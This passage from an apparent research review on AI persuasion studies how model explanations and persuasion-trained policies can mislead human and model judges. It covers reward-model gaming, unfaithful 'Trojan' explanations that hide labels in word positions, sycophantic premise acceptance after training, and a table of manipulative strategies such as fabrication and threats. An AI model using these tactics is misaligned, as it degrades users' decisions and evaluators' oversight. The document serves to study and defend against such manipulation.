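Moore and colleagues found a cruder failure in simulated readers. They replaced GPT-5 with a script that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the claim. An ordinary prompted model playing the reader moved an average of 7.6 points out of 100 further in response to the script than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the script moved the simulated reader by 89 points, compared with less than one point for GPT-5.

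They then ranked the script alongside five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second of the six with the ordinary simulated reader, but last with one that Moore and colleagues had designed to resist this kind of error. The second reader has a small network of related beliefs, and a fixed rule determines how far each claim in a message moves each belief. This design makes it less easily misled, but it was barely better than the ordinary reader at reproducing particular people's final views, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of simulated reader can therefore determine which persuader ranks highest, and there is still little evidence for preferring one simulated reader over another.

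### Agreement about which argument is better

Models do much better at picking the argument that people rate more highly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested two prompted judges on 15,000 pairs from the IBM dataset of scored arguments. The judges were a small (4B) and a larger (31B) version of Google's open model Gemma 4. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as resolved only if the judge preferred the same argument both times.

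Among the pairs each judge resolved, the small judge picked the argument that people preferred 78.5% of the time, and the large judge 80.4%. They differed mainly in how many pairs they left unresolved, 33.5% for the small judge and 10.7% for the large one. If coin flips decided those pairs, the judges would pick the preferred argument in about 69% and 77% of all pairs.

Both judges were much more accurate when people clearly preferred one argument. They were right on 93% and 95% of the pairs they resolved when the human scores differed by more than 0.75, but on only 55% and 57% when the scores differed by 0.25 or less. People are also inconsistent on pairs this close.

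On the kappa scale, 78.5% and 80.4% correspond to about 0.57 and 0.61, at least three times the best result on ChangeMyView. Much of the gap comes from what the models had to predict in each study. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels out many individual differences, while a delta records one person's response. A judge comparing two arguments only has to rank them, but a model that sees a single reply must also set a threshold for what would change someone's mind, and the models' thresholds varied widely. The DeepMind percentages also exclude the pairs on which the judge gave inconsistent answers or declared a tie, and they include many pairs with a wide gap in quality. On the close pairs, the judges were right about as often as the models on ChangeMyView.

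The studies therefore do not contradict each other. A prompted judge can predict fairly well which argument people will rate more highly but still be poor at predicting which one will change a particular reader's mind. Developers of explanation scorers also face the hardest comparisons, because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare several answers by the same model to the same prompt, and these may be close in quality.

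### What training on the judge changed

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then used the small judge as a reward model to test whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions also learns to judge them well. They extracted 156 dilemmas between two conflicting duties from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward, minus a penalty for length.

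By the second pass through the dilemmas, the policy's use of words like "must" and "should" had already risen by about one standard deviation from the first pass. No other feature of the writing was more strongly linked to the reward. Words like "because" and "though" became rarer. The policy was giving more instructions and fewer reasons or concessions, but it also used "may" and "might" more often, so its writing had not simply become more dogmatic.

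The trained model was more consistent on new moral questions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the model ambiguous dilemmas with two options, then reversed the order of the options. The reversal changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. A developer who tracked only this figure would conclude that the model's moral judgement had improved.

Tests of the judgements themselves did not support that conclusion. The model's accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Sycophancy hardly changed. When shown the same personal conflict from each side, the model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. It also accepted the assumptions built into a user's question in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may take the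 easiest premise available, the one the user just supplied.

The training improved how good a verdict sounded more than how well-founded it was. A judge swayed by rhetoric does not fully explain this. On the policy's own arguments, the reward most closely tracked the judge's rating of how well an argument dealt with objections, then its rating of the logic, and lastly its rating of the rhetoric. The instructions also asked for good arguments by a respected standard, and the judge largely agreed with people about human-written arguments.

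Training also made the model a less reliable judge. It left 47.3% of the IBM pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%, though it was about as accurate as before on the pairs that both versions resolved. These results come from one small model, trained once in each of three configurations, and no person rated the arguments it learned to write. The loss of accuracy on fables was small but appeared in all three configurations.

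### Readers who are free to leave

A scorer could predict belief shifts in a study perfectly and still be a poor measure of influence outside it. In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to take part in a conversation. These participants have agreed to give the AI their attention, and they usually read to the end.

AI seems to persuade partly by supplying a lot of information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that elite debaters who had lost to an AI could match it after practising against it, once the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. The AI's advantage therefore depends on readers being willing to read more text than a person could type in the same time.

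*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting someone's attention is the difficult part of persuasion. It describes an experiment in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points out of 100. The advantage looks smaller outside experiments. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs campaigns $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

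In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published in November 2026 after the US midterm elections, the economics writer Karthik Tadepalli argues that the effects measured in studies do not carry over to the real world. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. If the campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply, and even if the conversation moves each of them by 10 points, average opinion across the whole group moves by only 0.17 points. The average shift is this small because so few voters reply, even though the chatbot in this example is exactly as persuasive as in the experiment.

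Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the known spending on AI-generated advertisements, while polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence because the advertisements are one-way messages, unlike the conversations in the experiments, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Polling errors also have many causes and could easily hide an effect of a fraction of a point.

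Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once a conversation has begun. Linch also counts getting attention and building relationships, and by that broader definition puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch accepts the experimental results but doubts how far they generalize. Even the real donations in the canvassing experiment were fractions of a pound.

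The secret experiment on ChangeMyView is a partial counterexample, because its readers were unpaid and hadn't been told they were in a study. GPT-4o changed minds there at a rate that few human users matched. But those readers had asked strangers to argue with them, so GPT-4o did not have to get their attention first.

For a reward model, the gap depends on where the labels come from. Meta's click data partly reflect whether an advertisement got people's attention, since people scrolling through Facebook could ignore it. Before-and-after surveys of paid participants contain few examples of readers giving up, so a scorer trained on these surveys has little basis for penalising a long, dense explanation that most people would abandon after the first line.

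## Persuasive, accurate, faithful and informative explanations

A persuasiveness score measures only one of the things a reader may want from an explanation. The reader may also want true statements about the world, a correct account of how the model reached its answer, and help deciding whether to believe that answer. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. The table gives an invented example of each, using the question of whether air moves faster over or under a wing.

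| Property | What it requires | An explanation with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | The reader's belief in the answer rises | The confident story about two streams that must meet again, from a model that simply remembered the answer and would argue just as confidently for a wrong one |
| Accurate | Its statements about the world are true | "Air is mostly nitrogen", attached to every answer |
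| Faithful | It reports how the model reached its answer | "Air prefers the higher path", from a model that really used this false rule, and uses rules just as odd for its right and wrong answers alike |
| Informative | It helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones | "Air is heavier underneath, so it moves faster there", from a model that makes up absurd reasons only when its answer is wrong |

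The last example rightly lowers the reader's belief in the answer it supports, because that answer is wrong. It also shows that informativeness depends on a whole set of explanations. Absurd reasons work as a warning if they come only with wrong answers, but the reader learns nothing from them if they come with every answer.

Explanations usually have some of these properties and lack others. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning can be a valid proof of its answer without being the computation that produced it. Such reasoning is accurate and probably persuasive, but unfaithful. A model can also reach a wrong answer through a flawed process and describe that process correctly, which makes the explanation faithful but of little use to someone who trusts it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes both cases and treats convincing but unfaithful explanations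 as the greater concern, since they can make wrong answers look right.

### Why human ratings miss faithfulness

The distinction is older than explanations written by language models. In 2017, an explanation usually meant a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that approximated a complex one. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, called an explanation descriptive if it matched the complex model as closely as its format allowed. A persuasive explanation matches it less closely to suit its readers. By this definition, even cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it is a step toward persuasion.

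Herman worried about how researchers evaluate explanations. People tend to trust an explanation that fits what they already think, so a method can get better ratings if its explanations match users' mistaken beliefs more closely. Researchers then publish the methods with the best ratings and build on them, which makes the bias worse.

One of Herman's remedies is to work in two steps: build the most faithful explanation possible, measure how well it matches the model, and only then adapt it to readers. The other is to put the reader's expectations into the training objective explicitly, with a term such as

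$$C \sum_i \big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}$ is what the user expects for case $x_i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C$, between 0 and 1, is how much users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a borrower will repay a loan, while the user expects 30%. If a developer sets $C$ to 0.5 and adds this term to an ordinary squared-error term for matching the model, the total is lowest when the explanation predicts 70%. The user will find that easier to accept, but it understates the model's prediction by 20 percentage points.

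Later work did not always distinguish the properties. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) warned that pursuing user satisfaction too far could produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system. But they also defined "persuasibility" as usefulness to users, measured by satisfaction or comprehension. That definition does not separate liking an explanation from benefiting from it.

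Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from "plausibility", their term for how convincing an explanation is to people, which other researchers call persuasiveness. They argue that people should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because they can't see how the model reached its answer and so can only rate plausibility. Anyone who could see it would not need the explanation. As an example of what could go wrong, they describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

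Developers therefore can't train a reward model to score faithfulness by asking people which explanation looks more faithful, because the votes would measure persuasiveness instead. Accuracy is less of a problem, because raters with enough time and expertise can check some statements against outside sources.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. These highlights are informative, because users would trust the nicer-looking ones and make better decisions. But they are completely unfaithful, because they have no connection with how the system works.

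The reverse can happen too. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor labels the text using only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received no other input. But the selector could choose the label itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking words near the start of a film review if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether such codes were possible, they trained another model to predict a system's label from only the positions of the selected words. For one system, it was correct on 69% of film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. This does not prove that the predictor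 used the positions, but a reader could study the selected words carefully and still miss information that their positions give the predictor.

### Comparing belief with the outcome

Informativeness is easier to measure than faithfulness because it depends on the reader and the right answer, not on the model's internals. Bilgic and Mooney's *Explaining Recommendations* (2005) provides a suitable test for systems that recommend books or films. It compares the rating a user gives an item after seeing only the explanation with the rating the same user gives after trying it. If the explanation was informative, the two ratings should be close. An explanation that merely sells the item will produce a high first rating and a lower second one.

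Suppose a reader would rate three books 5, 3 and 1 after reading them. The numbers are invented.

| Explanations | Ratings before reading the books | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about every book | 5, 5, 5 | 2 |
| Lukewarm about every book | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Different for each book | 4, 3, 2 | 0 |

A researcher can use the average overestimate to detect enthusiastic explanations, but telling lukewarm explanations from useful ones also requires checking whether the first ratings correlate with the second.

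When a model explains its answer to a factual question, the reader usually decides whether to accept or reject the answer, and that decision can be checked by finding out whether the answer was right. An explanation can change the decision by making the reader better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or by making the reader more willing to accept any answer.

### Signal detection

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. The theory treats each answer as having some apparent correctness in the judge's eyes. Right answers look more correct on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every answer that looks more correct than some threshold. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, $c$, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them.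 If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A judge that rejects a random 10% of answers has a $d'$ of 0, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a $c$ of about −1.28, because it accepts the other 90%. A judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of 0.

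Cai and colleagues built their benchmark, JUPE, to calculate both numbers. Its main set has 180 questions about medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. These are the questions left after removing any that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged as faulty. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly, and also wrote the explanations. For the plain explanations, it received the picture, the question and its own answer, and was told to explain in 80 to 100 words why this was the answer, without inventing visual details. The judges did not see the correct answer.

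Signal detection can be applied to the average rejection rates of the 14 judges.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, $R_w$ | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected, $R_r$ | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| $z(R_w)$ | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| $z(R_r)$ | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Discriminability, $d'$ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The judges became much more willing to accept answers, but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a neutral threshold and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge with a $d'$ of 0.54 would be correct 61% of the time, and one with a $d'$ of 0.61 would be correct 62% of the time.

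Cai and colleagues got much the same result when they calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and discriminability rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The second interval is wide enough to include a real gain or loss in discriminability, so the evidence that the criterion shifted is much stronger than the evidence that nothing else changed.

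Overall accuracy hides most of the increase in wrong answers accepted. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 right ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, became more accurate even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points.

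### What moved the judges

Cai and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply reacting to more text by giving them vacuous explanations, which mention "several key visual elements" and careful examination but nothing about the question. These moved the criterion slightly toward rejection, by 0.08. Explanations taken from a different question moved it 0.95 toward rejection, and the judges then rejected 54% of the right answers. So the judges seem to shift toward acceptance only when the explanation argues for the particular answer.

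Judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" when they saw a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they saw a vacuous text. Ordinary inconsistency therefore explains some of the reversals, but not most of them.

The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the explanations for different reasons. Gemini's criterion moved by 0.11 or 0.12 toward rejection whether the explanation was plain, deliberately persuasive or vacuous, so the content made almost no difference. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its $d'$ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, the largest gain of any judge, but also by 0.29 with vacuous ones, so perhaps only part of the gain came from what the explanations contained. On a second set of questions, about locating objects in pictures, explanations did make Luna more likely to accept wrong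 answers.

Persuasive language did not explain the effect. Three models rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for rhetoric, meaning any attempt to sway the reader beyond describing the evidence, such as flattery or urgency. Across the 41 persuasion techniques, the correlation between this rating and how much a technique lowered rejection of wrong answers was 0.00. Threats, rated highest for rhetoric, lowered rejection by 15.2 percentage points, and dense information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. No technique averaged above 3, so the result is weak evidence about very heavy rhetoric. But it suggests that developers can't make explanations safe for model judges by penalising persuasive wording.

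The effect may be larger in ordinary use, because reward models usually receive an answer and its explanation as a single text, while the main JUPE test labels them separately. When Cai and colleagues merged the two, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

Changing the judge's instructions helped some models. Compared with explanations alone, telling judges to be conservative about accepting an answer increased their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter, and telling them to work out their own answer first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but slightly lowered InternVL3.5 8B's. Persuasive explanations can mislead even judges that can solve the question themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered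 correctly 93% of the time, these explanations cut their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

### When people read the explanations

People may use explanations differently than models do. Marusich and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for their experiment with GPT-4o's predictions of incomes and exam results. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately, and become worse at judging when to be confident.

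None of the three was confirmed. Neither accuracy nor the match between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and only the neutral explanations clearly made people follow the AI more often. The increase was smaller and borderline for mildly persuasive explanations, and smallest for extremely persuasive ones, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to use propaganda and logical fallacies.

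GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy a little. It probably did not because people also followed wrong predictions more often. In analyses that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance, people's tendency to follow the AI rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. The JUPE judges shifted in a similar way, but if anything, people in this experiment distinguished less between right and wrong predictions. When the explanations were persuasive, 23% of people beat the AI's accuracy, compared with 31% for the other two groups, but that difference was not significant. People who read extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide. Because these analyses were exploratory, their results are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment than as findings.

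Similarly, in a separate experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered correctly 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. People who also got explanations were more accurate because they followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanations did not make its errors easier to spot. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. They followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement had no bearing on whether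 the advice was right.

Based on the JUPE averages, plain explanations would raise the judges' accuracy from 68% to 73% if 75% of the answers were right, but lower it from 51% to 44% if only 25% were right. A developer who tests explanations with a model that is usually right may therefore conclude that the explanations help readers judge its answers, when they have only made readers more likely to agree.

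## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

An explanation that makes readers more willing to agree without helping them judge the claim is not necessarily manipulative, because they may have good reason to trust a model that is usually right. Whether an influence is manipulative depends largely on how it works, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

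The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. In its running example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good reasons to give her. He might exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or threaten to end their friendship.

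Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes them want a drink. Taken literally, this definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about her choice. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it includes a graphic warning about smoking, or wearing a suit to an interview. Another version requires the influence to be hidden. This covers framing, since patients seem more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, and few would notice why. But it excludes a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

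*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential. On this account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something minor. Deception is therefore one kind of manipulation. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to this account. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya and means it, she has no false belief and her worry is appropriate.

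The pressure account places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. It fits emotional blackmail, as when a doctor will plainly be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But it misses cases like Iago's, who ruins Othello by planting suspicions without pressuring him.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers both kinds of case but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle's *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026) argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. The account is weaker on pressure, because a parent who buys a nagging child a phone because the peace is worth the money may not have made a mistake.

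Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is careless influence, which may be hidden or open. The manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason. This definition suits a model trained only to shift beliefs, because the training rewards whatever works, and nobody has to attribute malice to the model. More awkwardly, the definition also covers a salesman who would say anything but gives his customer only good reasons, because true and relevant facts happen to sell best.

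Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will succeed. Shlomo Cohen, for example, holds that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, a detector should report a degree of manipulation rather than a yes or no.

### How a feeling of clarity can end an inquiry

*The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, suggests why the confident wing explanation is so satisfying, which none of these accounts explains. Nguyen argues that people cannot investigate everything, so they treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop. That feeling often accompanies real understanding but can occur without it, so someone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop thinking before they find an explanation's flaws.

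Part of the evidence comes from research on fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to accept an idea that is familiar or a statement in a more legible font. This shortcut is sensible where most of the statements people meet are true, but it can be exploited elsewhere. Nguyen thinks a fuller imitation of understanding is more dangerous. When people understand something, they see how scattered facts fit together and can easily explain new ones. Conspiracy theories offer the same experience. The imitation only has to last until the reader stops asking questions, and its maker can adjust it for appeal because it doesn't have to be true.

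The wing story, in which air speeds up over the top of a wing because it must rejoin the air passing below, works this way. It gives readers a tidy cause that is easy to repeat to others. Asking why the two streams have to meet again would expose the flaw, but a satisfied reader doesn't ask. The careful explanation leaves the reader wondering how the wing's shape and angle determine the air's speed. Measuring belief immediately after reading may therefore favour the wing story over the sounder explanation, because the wing story leaves readers with fewer questions.

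Nguyen adds that an environment can exploit people without anyone intending it. If a feature survives because it seduces people, seduction is part of its function, whatever its designer intended. Best-of-n selection on a persuasiveness score could preserve false clarity in this way, even without any intent to mislead. Nguyen presents the account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. A feeling of clarity also cannot identify manipulation by itself, because good explanations feel clear too.

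### Definitions made for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A researcher can find such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a person's state of mind. A policy rewarded for shifting beliefs has such a path, because its text changes the reader's belief and the belief determines the reward. But software that chooses maths exercises to improve pupils' results also has a path through their beliefs, so an incentive alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching.

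Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This requires no claim about consciousness. If the definition of manipulation left out intent, a single harmful accident would count as manipulation, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. A teenager who nags a parent would then be coercing the parent, which is an odd result. Covertness is also hard to test, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

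Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Measuring it requires estimating what the person would have believed without the system and judging which changes in belief are bad.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that the system hides from them, and measures its effect by how much people's beliefs shift. Another experiment could use this same measure of damage as a reward for persuasiveness.

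*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method of influence. Both are likely to change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. Because these definitions require only likely effects, a checker does not have to prove that a text misled a particular reader or that its writer meant it to.

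Harm can come from the process of persuasion or from its outcome. Someone might offer excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. The outcome is bad, but nobody manipulated anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since one speaker often does both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies.

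### Eleven misaligned strategies

A developer who wants to penalise manipulation in training needs something more concrete than these definitions. Wei and colleagues use a list of 42 persuasion strategies, adapted from earlier work, and classify 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. They apply the list to a game in which one model plays a prosecutor and another a juror. The game is based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The evidence in each case is fixed, so a checker can compare the prosecutor's claims with it.

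| Misaligned strategy | Group | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Distortive | States facts that the evidence does not contain |
| Misrepresentation | Distortive | Distorts a real piece of evidence |
| False promises | Distortive | Offers rewards that will never come |
| Rumours | Distortive | Presents gossip or hearsay as part of the record |
| Belief coercion | Coercive | Dictates the probability or decision the reader should reach |
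| Authority impersonation | Coercive | Speaks as an official entitled to direct the reader |
| Procedural manipulation | Coercive | Misstates the rules, such as who has the burden of proof |
| Social punishment | Coercive | Uses group pressure to force agreement |
| Creating dependency | Coercive | Makes the reader reliant on the writer |
| Threats | Coercive | Threatens bad consequences |
| Discouragement | Coercive | Lowers the reader's confidence |

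The two groups correspond roughly to trickery and pressure. Wei and colleagues leave out most influence that bypasses reason, because they class framing, anchoring, time pressure and appeals to confirmation bias as aligned. They also class priming as aligned, although they define it as often unconscious. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, list anchoring and some kinds of framing among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion. Wei and colleagues' list does include belief coercion, which covers a prosecutor telling the juror that guilt is over 90% likely, though many people would consider that ordinary advocacy. A model that uses none of the misaligned strategies on this list could still be manipulative by other definitions, and Wei and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

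Another language model detects the strategies. Asking it to find fabricated evidence proved unreliable, so it instead lists specific new facts in the argument, such as a named person, an object or a date, that appear nowhere in the evidence. In one case, a prosecutor model cited surveillance video that was not in the evidence. Drawing too strong a conclusion from the evidence does not count as one of the strategies. If a witness saw a man of the defendant's build near a shop, claiming that the witness identified the defendant inside it is misrepresentation, but arguing that the sighting points to the defendant is not.

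In a check of 30 games, reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts 95% of the time (kappa 0.81). That is high, but they were checking verdicts the model had already given, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

### What a checker has to examine

A reward model usually sees a question and a text. That is enough to recognise only some kinds of manipulation.

| Where the evidence lies | What it can help establish |
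|---|---|
| The text alone | Threats, group pressure, dictating the reader's conclusion |
| The text and the relevant facts | False information, misrepresentation, selective omission |
| The writer and its training | Incentives, intent, carelessness, deliberate deception |
| The reader | Covertness, harm, mistakes the text induced |

The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues depends on more than one of these. A checker can spot a fake expert by comparing the text with the facts, but can't tell whether a text exploits a bias without knowing how people usually react. The trickery account has two versions that need different evidence. In one, the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, so a checker has to know what the writer thinks. In the other, the belief or emotion only has to be faulty in fact.

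### Hard cases

Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but they give the passenger a false idea of the danger. To see how much selection can mislead, suppose five facts each double the odds that a claim is true, five others each halve them, and all ten are independent. A reader who starts at 50% and learns all ten stays at 50%. A reader who learns only the five in favour, and assumes there are no others, reaches odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. A persuasiveness score would show a 47-point gain, and a fact-checker would find no false statements.

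El-Sayed and colleagues call selectively leaving out facts "cherry-picking" and include it among their mechanisms. Wei and colleagues have no category for it, and they instruct their prosecutor to reveal evidence strategically. Their juror at least knows that the prosecutor may be leaving things out, but a person reading a chatbot's explanation may not suspect it. Every explanation omits something, so a better test than omission alone is whether the missing facts would change the reader's conclusion.

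A writer can also include too many facts. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and reports that models that packed in more facts persuaded people better. With enough facts, a reader can inspect any one of them but not all. Suppose an explanation contains 40 facts, two of them false, and the reader has time to check four at random. The chance of finding a false one is about 19%. If all 40 are true, the reader still accepts most of them on trust, which may be reasonable if the writer is reliable. El-Sayed and colleagues treat technical language the audience cannot understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, and the same reasoning plausibly applies to giving readers more facts than they can check. A persuasiveness score would rise whether readers weighed the evidence or gave up checking it.

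The confident wing explanation is a bad argument for a correct conclusion, so it would get full marks even under a score that rewarded only movement towards the truth. But the reader still has a false belief about why the conclusion is true, and will reason wrongly about a flat paper aeroplane, whose upper and lower surfaces are the same length. In Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, manipulation can similarly lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. A fact-checker would catch the false step in the wing explanation, but might miss a bad argument made of true statements, such as "wings are curved on top and aeroplanes fly, so the air above must move faster", because the error is in the inference.

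Emotional appeals are harder to judge from their wording. A frightening photograph on a cigarette packet fits the danger it warns about, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that relevant emotions belong in good reasoning. They class fearmongering, which exaggerates or invents dangers, as manipulative. Wei and colleagues count appeals to guilt, fear and anger as aligned, without requiring the emotion to be proportionate. The version of trickery that concerns faulty emotions gives the most useful test, which is whether the fear is appropriate to the risk. Applying this test requires facts about the risk, because warnings about smoking and flying could be equally alarming even though smoking is more dangerous. A persuasiveness score would favour whichever warning changed readers' views more, even if it was exaggerated, while penalising all emotional language would also penalise the warning about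 smoking.

In the last case, the writer does not know the claim is false. A physics teacher who sincerely repeats the wing story is mistaken, but most people would not call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception requires the sender to believe the claim is false. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues has no such requirement, so a model that sincerely misrepresented the facts could count as manipulative if this was likely to degrade readers' decisions. Wei and colleagues count a fabrication as false information whether or not the model recognises it, and test separately whether it does. A model that knows its claim is false needs different training from one that does not, but the persuasiveness score is the same either way because it depends only on how far the sentence moves readers.

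Inaccuracy and manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same. The teacher's mistake is inaccurate but, on most accounts, not manipulative, while the list of real plane crashes is manipulative even though every item is true. Among the 11 misaligned strategies, threats, social punishment, discouragement, creating dependency and belief coercion can all work without any false statement of fact, so a developer could subtract points for every factual error and still reward all five.

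## Why optimising persuasiveness could favour manipulation

A developer can reward manipulation without wanting it, and without training a model that intends to deceive anyone. The argument has four premises:

1. The score rises with the reader's belief, whether or not the claim is true.
2. Some misleading texts move readers as much as the best honest ones do.
3. Optimisation finds those texts.
4. Nothing else in the objective counts against them.

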